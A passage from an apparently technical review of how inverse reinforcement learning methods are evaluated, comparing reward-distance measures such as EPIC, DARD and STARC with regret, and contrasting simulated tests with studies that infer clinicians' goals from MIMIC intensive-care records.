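Suppose an IRL method returns reward A with a treatment cost of 0.59 instead of 0.2. Treating raises the chance of stability by 0.6, which is still slightly more than the cost, so treating remains the best choice and the regret is zero. If the learned reward is then used in a ward where treatment works with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the benefit falls to 0.5 and waiting becomes the best choice under the learned reward. Under the true reward, treating would earn 5 points in that ward and waiting earns 2, so the regret is 3.

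Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid. Two rewards lead to the same route if every move goes as planned. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of them is a detour that loses a point but keeps the agent away from a cliff with a reward of −4. On the grid without slipping, the rollout method would show no difference between the two rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

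An error in the learned reward also has no effect on regret until it changes a decision. Raising the treatment cost from 0.59 to 0.61 would raise the regret in the original ward from 0 to 4. The EPIC distance from A, with equal weights on all transitions, would rise only from 0.167 to 0.174, while the STARC distance, on the halved scale, would jump from 0 to 1. EPIC therefore can't predict regret exactly in any one ward, although the distance of 0.167 is a sign that the reward with the 0.59 treatment cost may fail elsewhere.

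### Three experiments on distance and performance

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from artificial data. One came from fitting a neural network to the true reward's values and one from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. The other two came from adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together on expert demonstrations. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other also depended on the action. They added Mirage, the reward built to exploit gaps in the sampled transitions.

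They measured every distance in the first maze. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in that maze and in a second one with the wall in a different place. A policy from the first maze would run into the wall in the second. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random transitions | EPIC, mixed transitions | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
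| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two rewards with small distances worked in both mazes, and the two with large distances failed in both. The distance measured in one maze therefore predicted success in the other, which the return from the first maze alone could not guarantee. Gleave and colleagues also tracked the rewards during training and describe distance and regret as highly correlated, but give no coefficient.

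Still, four learned rewards in two widely separated groups are weak evidence. They show that EPIC can distinguish a good reward from a bad one, but not that it can rank two good ones. In the second maze, the reward with the smallest distance came second. The maze results also don't show that EPIC is better than NPEC or ERC, because both put the four learned rewards in the same order as EPIC did on mixed transitions. Mirage had the smallest distance on random transitions, yet it produced some of the worst policies.

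For IRL, the AIRL results matter most because those were the only rewards inferred from demonstrations. In the first maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the true reward's −5.2. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths that AIRL's own policy took, but not on the paths a new policy explored while learning. An IRL paper that reports only the returns of policies trained alongside the reward has tested how well those policies imitate the demonstrations, and the reward may still be useless as a treatment goal.

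Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD with returns in the bouncing-ball task and in a task where a robotic arm reaches for a target. In each task they used the true reward and five others. Three were hand-made or artificially trained to check the measures, and two were rewards that a researcher could learn in practice. The table gives those two, with distances on random transitions.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
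|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | fitted to shaped values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robotic arm | fitted to shaped values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robotic arm | learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order for the robotic arm, where the policy trained on the reward with the smaller distance earned less than half as much as the other. In the bouncing-ball task, EPIC distances ranged from 0 to 0.69 among rewards whose policies all earned about 12, because EPIC uses impossible transitions, which DARD avoids. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both tasks, and did so again on an expert's transitions. But the sizes of DARD distances are of little use for comparisons across tasks. A distance of 0.110 went with a loss of about 10% of the return in one task, while 0.064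 went with a loss of about 60% in the other. Wulfe and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and none of their rewards came from IRL.

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test. They generated random decision problems with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards. They then calculated how well each of 223 measures correlated with regret:

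| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, root of summed squares | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's standard form in 40 of 42 combinations of scaling and distance formula, so STARC's advantage did not depend on one particular combination. The choice of scaling and distance formula also matters. EPIC's standard form had a correlation of only 0.052 when followed by two formulas based on the largest single difference.

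The STARC theorems are about worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, but this experiment measured regret only for policies that were optimal for one of the two rewards, which is closer to what an experimenter wants to know about a learned reward. Problems with 32 states are also small enough to solve exactly, so training errors should have had little effect. The main limitation is that the rewards were random. Two random rewards differ a little everywhere, whereas the errors of an IRL method tend to occur where the expert supplied no examples. The correlation of 0.86 over random pairs may not hold for a learned reward's errors.

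### Evidence from designed rewards

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports almost no relationship between EPIC distance and performance. It studies methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward supplied with the simulated task. They did this for up to 2,800 rewards, across four methods, 14 robotics tasks, ten random seeds and five rounds.

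They then ranked the rewards within each task by benchmark score and pooled the tasks. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.08 on ten robotic-arm tasks from the Meta-World suite and +0.08 on four movement tasks. On individual tasks, it ranged from about −0.4 to +0.4. Further rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. In the robotic-arm tasks, their distance from it fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

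This looks like a contradiction of the earlier experiments, but the studies differ in several ways.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model designed rewards from a description of the task. It did not see the reference reward, and there were no demonstrations from an expert pursuing that reward. The reference is only one way of scoring the task, so a designed reward can differ from it and work just as well. An IRL method, by contrast, tries to recover the particular reward behind an expert's decisions, so a simulated test can fairly count any reward that isn't equivalent to it as an error.

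EPIC's theorem limits the loss of return under the reference reward, but the benchmark also measured a different outcome, scoring the robotic arms by the share of attempts that succeeded. A policy can succeed often yet earn less of the reference reward because of how it moves. This explanation is weaker for the movement tasks, where the score was a physical quantity such as distance travelled and the reference reward was mostly forward speed minus a penalty for effort. That score and reward should nearly agree, yet the correlation was no stronger than for the arms.

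The sampling may explain more. The researchers computed distances from 1,024 transitions of a competent policy and used 128 samples to remove the shaping, while Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples for each step. As with Mirage, transitions from a competent policy can hide how a reward scores mistakes, which a policy often makes during training.

Finally, the study compared only the best reward from each round. The average distance was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the robotic-arm tasks, against 0.65 for random rewards, so most of the bad rewards were already gone, and a narrower range of data weakens a correlation. The maze experiment's clear result comes from the gap between rewards at 0.06 or less and rewards at 0.4 or more, and the order among its good rewards was also unreliable. On this reading, the studies agree more than their main results suggest, because both are consistent with reward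 distance identifying bad rewards but not reliably predicting which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

Shaping is another reason to expect this. EPIC deliberately ignores it, but it affects how quickly an algorithm learns, and the bouncing-ball returns differed between two rewards at distance zero. When training is limited, some of the variation in performance therefore comes from shaping, which the distance doesn't measure. In the 2026 study, the researchers trained each policy for one million steps and described the training setup as deliberately modest.

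No experiment has yet separated these explanations. It would help to recalculate the distances on a broad mixture of transitions, include the rejected rewards, and correlate the results with return under the reference reward. The researchers recorded that return throughout training, so they would not have to retrain the policies.

### What a high return leaves out

The same study shows that a policy can earn a high return while behaving harmfully. In a simulated task where a robot scratches a patient's itching arm, a trained policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In a walking task, a scripted policy that hopped facing backwards earned a reward comparable to those of the trained policies. Two of the researchers rated the videos themselves, so the ratings are limited evidence, but the force is a direct measurement.

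In a simulated IRL test, the true reward is correct by definition, so a method succeeds if it recovers that reward. Whether the resulting policy treats patients well depends on what the experimenter included in the reward. If the reward for a sepsis simulator depends only on survival and discharge, a policy with zero regret may still ventilate patients for longer than any clinician would accept.

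### Why one score is not enough

A reward distance and a regret can disagree. If the distance is small but the return is poor, the experimenter should first check the training by comparing the policy with ones trained on the true reward. If those do well, the sampled transitions have probably missed a region where the learned reward is wrong, as random transitions did with Mirage. A large distance with a good return suggests an error that doesn't affect the best policy in this ward, such as the treatment cost of 0.59. When the reward is a neural network, the large distance may only mean that the measure used impossible transitions, which DARD can check.

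Experimenters should also measure regret in more than one environment. In a simulator, they can make treatment less effective or patients sicker at the start, recompute the best policies for the learned and true rewards, and see where regret begins to rise. With the cost of 0.59, regret appears once the benefit of treatment drops below 59 percentage points, while with a cost of 0.25 it appears only below 25 points. Both rewards have zero regret in the original ward, but the second is much safer to use in a hospital where treatment works less well.

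## What have simulated tests found, and what was then claimed about clinicians?

Two studies each tested an IRL method in a simulator with a known reward, then applied it to MIMIC-III. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe clinicians' goals as weights on the predicted effects of treatment. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, replace the weights with curves and also test the earlier method on a reward it cannot represent.

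### Goals as weights on predicted effects

Bica and colleagues call their method CIRL, for counterfactual IRL. It assumes that the reward has the form

$$R(h_t,a_t) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{t+1}[a_t] \mid h_t\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the patient's history so far and $Y_{t+1}[a_t]$ stands for the next measurements if the patient receives treatment $a_t$. Suppose the measurements are tumour volume and side effects. A clinician who wants both to be low has two negative weights, and a larger weight on the tumour means more aggressive treatment.

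The method adapts Abbeel and Ng's procedure to the batch setting. It first fits a neural network that predicts the next measurements under each treatment. In every round, it uses those predictions instead of real trials to find the best policy for the current weights and to estimate that policy's feature expectations. It stops after at most 50 rounds and keeps the weights whose policy came closest to the clinicians'.

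Sicker patients receive more treatment, so the network in CIRL, like a simulator fitted to records, can wrongly predict that treatment is harmful. To correct this bias, the network summarises each history in a way that carries no information about which treatment followed. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An experimenter can ensure this in a simulator.

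### The tumour test

Bica and colleagues wrote a small simulator with two measurements and one treatment, which the clinician either gives or withholds. Each treatment in the last five steps lowers the tumour volume by 2.5 and raises the side-effect score by 0.5. A patient's course lasts 20 steps unless the tumour disappears or either measurement reaches its limit first (50 for the tumour, 15 for side effects). The true reward multiplies each measurement, as a fraction of its range, by a weight.

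They trained an expert for each pair of weights and made it choose treatments at random, with a higher $Q$ making a treatment more likely. They recorded 10,000 courses, using 9,000 to fit the prediction network and 1,000 to tune it. CIRL thus had to learn the dynamics from the demonstrations, as it would with patients.

The study tested whether CIRL could recover the reward itself by setting the true weights to −0.3 for the tumour and −0.7 for side effects, with a discount factor of 0.99, and running each method ten times. CIRL came closest to the true weights. A version with an ordinary prediction model also gave side effects more weight, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that used only the latest measurements failed to recover the weights. The study plots these results but doesn't report the errors as numbers.

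A short calculation suggests that this was not a demanding test of the exact weights. If both ranges start at zero, one treatment lowers the tumour measurement by 2.5/50 = 0.05 and raises the side-effect measurement by 0.5/15 ≈ 0.033. The two effects fade at the same rate, so if we ignore when the simulation stops, treatment is worthwhile whenever the tumour weight is more than two thirds the size of the side-effect weight. With weights that add up to −1, that means any tumour weight more negative than −0.4.

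An expert who never erred would then behave the same way with a tumour weight of −0.5 as with −0.7. The stopping rules and the expert's random choices add some information. A test of whether CIRL could distinguish experts with these two weights would have been useful, but Bica and colleagues plotted the recovered weights for only one true reward.

They tested the policies more widely, with three pairs of weights and two discount factors. The table gives the true returns at a discount factor of 0.99. DSFN is an earlier batch method from *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*. They extended it to use the patient's history.

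| Policy | Tumour −0.3, side effects −0.7 | Tumour −0.7, side effects −0.3 | Both −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −2.72 | −3.61 | −2.81 |
| CIRL | −2.89 | −3.92 | −3.41 |
| DSFN with history | −3.31 | −4.33 | −3.60 |
| Ordinary prediction model with history | −3.23 | −4.10 | −4.63 |
| Ordinary prediction model, latest measurements only | −3.78 | −4.42 | −4.90 |

CIRL had a higher return than the other methods in every setting. Its return fell short of the expert's by 0.17 in the first column, compared with 1.06 for the weakest method, but by 0.60 when the weights were equal. The study doesn't include a policy that treats at random or never treats, so there is no baseline for judging how serious a shortfall of 0.60 is.

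In the first setting, CIRL's policy matched 81.8% of the expert's actions, again the highest. However, action matching was only a rough guide to return. With equal weights, the original DSFN matched 73.4% of actions and had a return of −3.77, while the ordinary prediction model with history matched 71.4% and had a return of −4.63. That difference of 0.86 in return was larger than CIRL's shortfall.

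### What CIRL found about antibiotics

Bica and colleagues then applied CIRL to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care. In the learned reward, temperature had the largest weight, followed by white-cell count. They interpreted this as a preference for reducing both, and noted that it agrees with medical guidelines, since fever and a high white-cell count can be signs of a serious infection. Clinicians also tend to stop antibiotics when both return to normal.

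CIRL matched 83.4% of the clinicians' decisions, while the other four IRL methods matched between 70.1% and 77.5%. The comparison doesn't include a program that copies the decisions directly, so it can't show whether learning a reward made the predictions better or worse.

The agreement with guidelines is weaker evidence than it looks. A clinician may prescribe antibiotics because fever is a clue to the diagnosis, without aiming to lower the patient's temperature. CIRL's reward can only express the aim, because every weight applies to a predicted effect of treatment. If clinicians were using fever as a clue, the method could still give temperature a large weight if the network predicted a fall in temperature after antibiotics, and an auditor would then report a goal that the clinicians didn't have.

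Bica and colleagues say that their reward describes how clinicians effectively behave, without assuming that clinicians reason this way. They also list the linear form and the fixed weights as limitations. But they propose using the results to audit clinicians and find variation in their practice, and for that it matters whether the weights describe clinicians' goals.

### A reward with its best value in the middle

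Clinicians usually want a vital sign to stay within a range, which a weighted sum cannot represent. Chang and colleagues therefore use a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_j f_j(s'_j).$$

Here $s'_j$ is the value of variable $j$ at the next step. Plotting each curve $f_j$ shows which values have a higher reward.

Chang and colleagues learn the curves with AIRL, the adversarial method from the maze experiment. One program, the generator, chooses treatments, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's patient steps from the expert's. The discriminator contains the reward curves and a separate potential term to absorb shaping. The generator learns from the curves to act more like the expert, until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. They call their version CAIRL, for counterfactual AIRL,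 because its reward depends on the predicted next state, while the AIRL version they compare it with uses the current state.

The simulated test used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, which has 1,440 states, with two new rewards in place of its original reward for discharge and death. The values below are listed from the lowest level of each vital sign to the highest.

| Vital sign | Curved reward | Linear reward |
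|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −0.8, 0, −1 | −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 |
| Blood pressure | −1.2, 0, −0.6 | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 |
| Oxygen | −1, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Glucose | −0.8, −0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

The curved reward is highest when all four signs are normal. The linear reward would suit no real patient, because it gives 0.7 points for a low heart rate, low blood pressure, normal oxygen and very high glucose, but −0.4 points when all four are normal. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards may make no clinical sense. This doesn't weaken the test, because a method has to infer an odd reward from the decisions and can't succeed by producing a medically plausible one.

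The researchers computed the optimal policy exactly, generated 5,000 patient courses from it, and added a variable of random noise to the data. Because the reward is curved, a straight line captures little of how it varies with heart rate and glucose, although both affect it strongly. The best line through the three heart-rate values falls by only 0.1 per level, and the best line through the glucose values is flat.

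The table shows results for the curved reward with a discount factor of 0.9 and for the linear reward with a discount factor of 0.5. The study gives no distances for CIRL.

| Method | Return, curved reward | Distance, curved reward | Return, linear reward | Distance, linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −0.883 | 0 | 0.345 | 0 |
| CAIRL with curves | −0.894 | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.195 |
| AIRL with curves | −0.931 | 0.358 | 0.342 | 0.234 |
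| CAIRL with straight lines | −6.449 | 0.471 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| AIRL with straight lines | not reported | not reported | 0.343 | 0.358 |
| CIRL | −7.637 | not reported | 0.341 | not reported |

On the curved reward, CIRL's policy fell 6.75 points short of the expert. For comparison, a policy that kept a patient's heart rate too low for all 20 steps would lose about 7.0 points. On the linear reward, CIRL's return was close to the expert's, at 0.341 against 0.345, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it was 1.629 against 1.708.

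CIRL most likely did poorly on the curved reward because it assumes a weighted sum. The version of CAIRL with straight lines and Abbeel and Ng's method make the same assumption, and both did almost as poorly, the latter with a return of −6.112. This makes it less likely that the competing group that ran the test had simply tuned CIRL badly. CIRL had passed its own test, but that test used a reward of exactly the form it assumes, so it didn't show whether CIRL could handle a normal range.

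### Equal returns from different rewards

On the linear reward, four methods had returns between 0.342 and 0.344, within the reported uncertainty of the expert's 0.345. All four would have passed a test of return alone equally well, although the distance between their learned rewards and the true reward ranged from 0.195 to 0.358.

The two linear methods had the larger distances, even though the true reward was linear. Chang and colleagues traced this to glucose, where the learned slope had the wrong sign. The error had little effect on the policies' performance, probably because the treatments in this simulator barely influence glucose, so few decisions depend on its weight. But an auditor reading the same reward would wrongly conclude that the expert wanted low glucose, when it actually wanted high glucose.

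With the same linear reward, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the distance for the straight-line version of CAIRL from 0.343 to 0.016. A plausible explanation is that an expert who looks further ahead considers slow or indirect effects of treatment, so its choices reveal more about the reward.

CAIRL's result on the curved reward looks less complete when measured by distance than by return. Its return was within 0.011 of the expert's. Its distance, 0.282, was the smallest of any method but still 60% of the distance of the straight-line version, whose learned reward was flat. CAIRL found the correct general shape for all four vital signs and was the only method to find that the middle glucose level was best. It therefore seems to have recovered which values the expert preferred much better than how strongly the expert preferred them.

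These distances are not EPIC or STARC distances. Chang and colleagues shift each learned reward to an average of zero and multiply it by the factor $a$ that solves

$$\min_a \sum_j \sum_v \big|f^{\text{true}}_j(v) - a f^{\text{learned}}_j(v)\big|\, c(v),$$

where $c(v)$ counts how often the value $v$ occurs in the expert's data. Removing scale is reasonable, but the formula uses the true reward to choose the scale, so it always gives the learned reward its best possible score. A rule that doesn't look at the true reward, such as dividing each reward by its size, could only give the same distance or a larger one.

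The published formula also doesn't require $a$ to be positive, so a reward with every sign reversed would get a distance of zero. Because the counts come from an optimal expert's data, errors in states the expert avoids have little weight.

### From the sepsis simulator to hypotension records

Chang and colleagues then applied CAIRL to 9,404 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, to learn what clinicians were aiming for when they treated low blood pressure. They divided the first 72 hours of each stay into two-hour steps and distinguished four levels of fluid and four of vasopressor. Much of what had made the simulated test manageable was no longer available:

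| | Sepsis simulator | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | the simulator's own | a neural network fitted to the records |
| Best policy for a candidate reward | exact calculation | approximate training, held close to the clinicians' policy at first |
| Variables in the reward | four vital signs and one noise variable | 29 clinical variables |
| Treatment combinations | 8 | 16 |
| Scale of the learned reward | fitted to the true reward | set so that different models' curves cover similar ranges |
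| Evidence of success | true return and distance | action matching and agreement with guidelines |

The most important difference is in the dynamics. Chang and colleagues describe using the simulator's own dynamics as equivalent to having a perfectly trained prediction model. Their simulated test therefore doesn't show how well CAIRL works with an imperfect one, and they warn that a badly tuned prediction model could make the results meaningless. The tumour test of CIRL was harder in that CIRL had to estimate the dynamics, but easier in that its assumed form of reward was correct. With clinical records, the dynamics must be estimated and the assumed form of reward may be wrong, but neither study simulated both difficulties together.

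In the simulator, part of CAIRL's advantage over AIRL may come from the choice of true reward. Both true rewards depend on the patient's next state, which matches CAIRL's assumption, while AIRL used the current state. This is a mild form of the inverse crime. Testing a third true reward based on the current state would have shown how much the choice mattered.

### Similar accuracy, opposite goals

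On the patient records, Chang and colleagues compared six IRL methods with a program that copied clinicians' decisions. The copying program matched 72.0% of held-out decisions. The IRL methods matched between 73.8% and 74.8%, with the straight-line version of CAIRL at 74.8% and the version with curves at 74.7%.

Those two versions differed by only 0.1 percentage points in action matching, but they implied very different clinician preferences. The version with curves implied that clinicians preferred low lactate, oxygen in the blood below about 100, and patients who were conscious. The straight-line version implied the opposite on each of these, and also a preference for lower systolic pressure, which can't be the aim of treating hypotension. The straight-line policy gave fluids but never vasopressors, while the policy with curves gave both, often at higher doses than the clinicians used.

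Another experiment in the study explains why the accuracies were so similar. CAIRL keeps its policy close to a copy of the clinicians' policy during the first half of training. When Chang and colleagues removed this constraint, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Most of the 74.7% therefore seems to depend on the imitation that CAIRL starts from, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a score for the reward. Chang and colleagues make the same point, and argue that experts should inspect the learned reward because accuracy can't validate it.

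Their main evidence is therefore the shape of the reward curves. The reward rises once mean arterial pressure exceeds 65 mmHg and falls beyond 100. It drops when lactate exceeds 2, the inspired oxygen fraction exceeds 50% or bilirubin exceeds 1.2, and it is highest at temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees. These thresholds are close to the normal ranges that clinicians use, which the method was not given.

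Chang and colleagues compared the curves for arterial pressure and lactate with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. This is the best check in the paper because it concerns the goals of treatment. For the other variables, they relied on normal ranges from sources such as the Mayo Clinic, Healthline and Wikipedia. A normal range describes a healthy person, and a clinician treating low blood pressure may not be trying to bring every measurement into that range.

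Fluids and vasopressors, for example, are unlikely to change bilirubin much within two hours. If a treatment doesn't affect a variable, then a reward for that variable adds the same amount whichever treatment the clinician picks, and the decisions can't reveal it. The sharp threshold at 1.2 must then come from something other than the clinicians' decisions. It may come from the discriminator, which compared the clinicians' recorded next states with the generator's predicted ones. Any systematic error in the predictions would help it tell the two apart, and could end up in the curves. This could not have happened in the simulator, where both sides used the same dynamics.

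Some of the curves were also wrong. The reward remained high at a systolic pressure of around 200, at very low blood oxygen, and at a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues attribute the first two results to artefacts and say that a heart rate of 20 is probably too low to deserve a reward. They are probably right, but they recognised the errors only because they already knew what the answer should be. The same reasoning would have led them to dismiss an unexpected preference that clinicians really held.

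The straight-line results also cast doubt on the antibiotics study. In the hypotension records, the straight-line version of CAIRL rewarded higher temperatures without limit, while CIRL had found that clinicians prescribing antibiotics wanted temperature to fall. The patients and treatments differ, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But Chang and colleagues suggest that a linear model may reverse the sign of one variable to compensate for a poor fit in another. CIRL's two most prominent weights were for temperature and white-cell count, which both have a normal range, so a straight line may not describe clinicians' preferences about them well. Repeating the antibiotics study with curves would check these weights directly.

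### Other studies with simulated and clinical stages

*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, the 2019 paper that introduced DSFN, tested the method on three standard simulated control tasks: driving a car out of a valley, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part arm. The researchers trained an expert on each task's known reward and gave DSFN between 1 and 1,000 of the expert's demonstrations. DSFN needed about a tenth as much data as the earlier batch methods to approach the expert's performance. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour but did not report how far the learned rewards were from the true ones.

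They then studied vasopressor doses for 17,898 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. DSFN matched 79% of clinicians' choices among five dose levels, while two older IRL methods matched 39% and 36%. However, the imitation program that supplied DSFN's starting policy had already matched 80%, and DSFN didn't converge without it. As with CAIRL, the high accuracy mostly shows that the imitation was good.

The clinical claim was that clinicians valued a high vasopressor dose when blood pressure or platelet count was low or heart rate was high. Clinical experts found this sensible, but a reward for giving a drug in a certain state is hard to distinguish from a rule for when to give it. Low platelets are common in septic shock, so the learned reward may only reflect that clinicians give more vasopressor to patients in shock. If so, it restates the clinicians' policy and loses much of the advantage IRL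 should have over imitation.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, who moved from two toy tasks to hypotension records, tried to make the reward readable with a small decision tree that could handle only five variables. Chang and colleagues report that the tree matched 64% of decisions, compared with 71% for a neural network, and present their curves as a way to keep the reward readable without losing accuracy. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also worked with MIMIC-III and trained a new policy on the reward it had learned.

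In 2026, Benac and colleagues worked first with a cancer simulator and then with hypotension records in MIMIC-IV. The same year, Hao and colleagues moved learned rewards between versions of a sepsis simulator and tried to reduce the errors this introduces. The usual approach learns the reward first and then treats it as fixed, so errors from the first stage pass directly into the new policy. Hao and colleagues solve both stages together, which cancels the leading effect of one of these errors, and they report that their simulated results agree with their theory. Their method could help with moving a learned reward between hospitals.

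In *Simulation Modeling of Clinical Decision Making for Personalized Policy Identification*, Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2025) applied IRL to 541 assessments in which doctors rated a computer's predictions of diabetes risk. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew extra examples from the recorded assessments and tracked how the learned rewards changed, but they did not test the method against a known reward. Rewards learned from a doctor's own assessments generally settled within 600 additions, while those learned with examples from all specialities kept changing.

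They interpret the results as evidence that individual doctors and specialties differ in how they judge such predictions. Since nobody set a true reward, the experiment can show that a learned reward is stable but not that it is correct. Repeatedly sampling from one doctor's few assessments would tend to produce a stable answer anyway, because the added examples contain no new information.

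## Why can a method that passes in simulation fail on patient records?

Most simulated tests satisfy several assumptions, none of which is guaranteed to hold in hospital records. In these tests, the expert follows the behaviour model that the method assumes, the demonstrations contain everything the expert saw, and one reward guides every decision. The method either receives the dynamics or can estimate them without bias, and the expert gives each relevant treatment often enough for the method to learn about it.

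The example of the stable-or-unstable patient shows how each failure distorts the learned reward. As before, treatment works with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.2. The true reward is A, which has a treatment penalty of 0.2 points. Unless stated otherwise, the researcher uses maximum-entropy IRL with a temperature of 1, sets the value of stability at 1 point and infers only the treatment penalty.

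### Clinicians who make a different kind of mistake

Suppose the ward has two kinds of patient. Treatment raises the chance of stability by 60 percentage points for one kind and by 30 for the other, so it is worth its cost for both. The clinicians know this, but they forget to treat 5% of the time, whichever kind of patient they have. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the researcher infers both the value of stability $b$ and the treatment cost $c$, the odds of 19 to 1 give

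$$0.6b - c = \ln 19 \approx 2.94, \qquad 0.3b - c = \ln 19 \approx 2.94.$$

The only solution is $b = 0$ and $c = -2.94$, so the learned reward gives no points for a stable patient and 2.94 points for every treatment.

This learned reward has no regret in the original ward, because treating everyone is the best policy under both rewards. But an auditor reading it would report that the clinicians don't care whether patients become stable. In a hospital where the treatment doesn't work, treating everyone would still be the best policy under the learned reward.

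Real clinicians are unlikely to match any standard behaviour model exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) cite evidence that human behaviour differs observably from data generated by these models. Learning the behaviour model together with the reward does not solve this in general, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer both from a single data set.

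### Which errors in the assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in the assumptions leave the learned reward correct. In their analysis, the true reward $R^*$ produces the expert's policy through the real behaviour model $g$. The IRL method assumes a different model $f$ and returns a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The wrong assumption is harmless if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The analysis is for unlimited demonstrations, so this assumption is the only possible source of error.

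They compared three behaviour models. One is a perfect expert and another is maximum-entropy IRL. The third, Boltzmann rationality, uses the same exponential formula but calculates $Q$ as if all later decisions will be optimal. (In the example ward the last two coincide, because today's treatment does not affect the value of later decisions.)

| Assumed expert | What is wrong | Best policy still correct? | Ranking of all policies still correct? |
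|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | only the temperature | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann-rational | the pattern of mistakes, but the best treatment is still the most frequent | yes | not guaranteed |
| Maximum-entropy | only the temperature | yes | yes |
| Perfect | anything | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Any of the three | the discount factor or the dynamics | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

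The forgetful clinicians fit the second row. They choose the best treatment most often, so the best policy under the learned reward is correct even though the reward's values are wrong. The result for temperature holds only if the method can rescale the whole reward. A researcher who also fixes the value of stability can get the wrong sign for the treatment cost, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 0.2.

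The last row is the most worrying for clinical work, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and have to estimate the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that however small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one in STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated rewards are typically that far apart. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics would give a reward with similar policies.

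A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the researcher estimates that treatment works with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8. One reward that fits the clinicians' decisions gives a treated patient −20.4 points for becoming stable and 79.6 points for becoming unstable. Under the estimated dynamics, treating earns an average of

$$0.79 \times (-20.4) + 0.21 \times 79.6 = 0.6,$$

the same as under reward A. Under the real dynamics the average is −0.4, which is less than the 0.2 points for waiting, so the learned reward recommends waiting. The discount factor can cause the same problem. Adding 90 points to one step and subtracting 100 from the next has no effect on the total at a discount factor of 0.9, but adds 1 point at 0.89.

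No clinician would accept a reward of 79.6 points for a failed treatment. If the rewards for the two outcomes could differ by at most 1 point, an error of 0.01 in the probability would change the average by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorems therefore show that IRL's accuracy depends on restrictions the researcher has to justify separately, not that IRL usually fails on slightly wrong dynamics.

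Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the reward. The clinicians in the example would treat 50.5% of the time if the treatment cost were 0.58, and 49.5% of the time if it were 0.62. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but it would take about 40,000 decisions to be reasonably sure which is correct. If the wrong one were chosen, a patient would lose only 0.2 points in total, but an auditor would get the wrong answer about whether clinicians think the treatment is worthwhile.

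### Information missing from the record

Benac and colleagues describe doctors who correctly give treatment X to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment Y to those with high blood pressure. But the data set doesn't include blood pressure.

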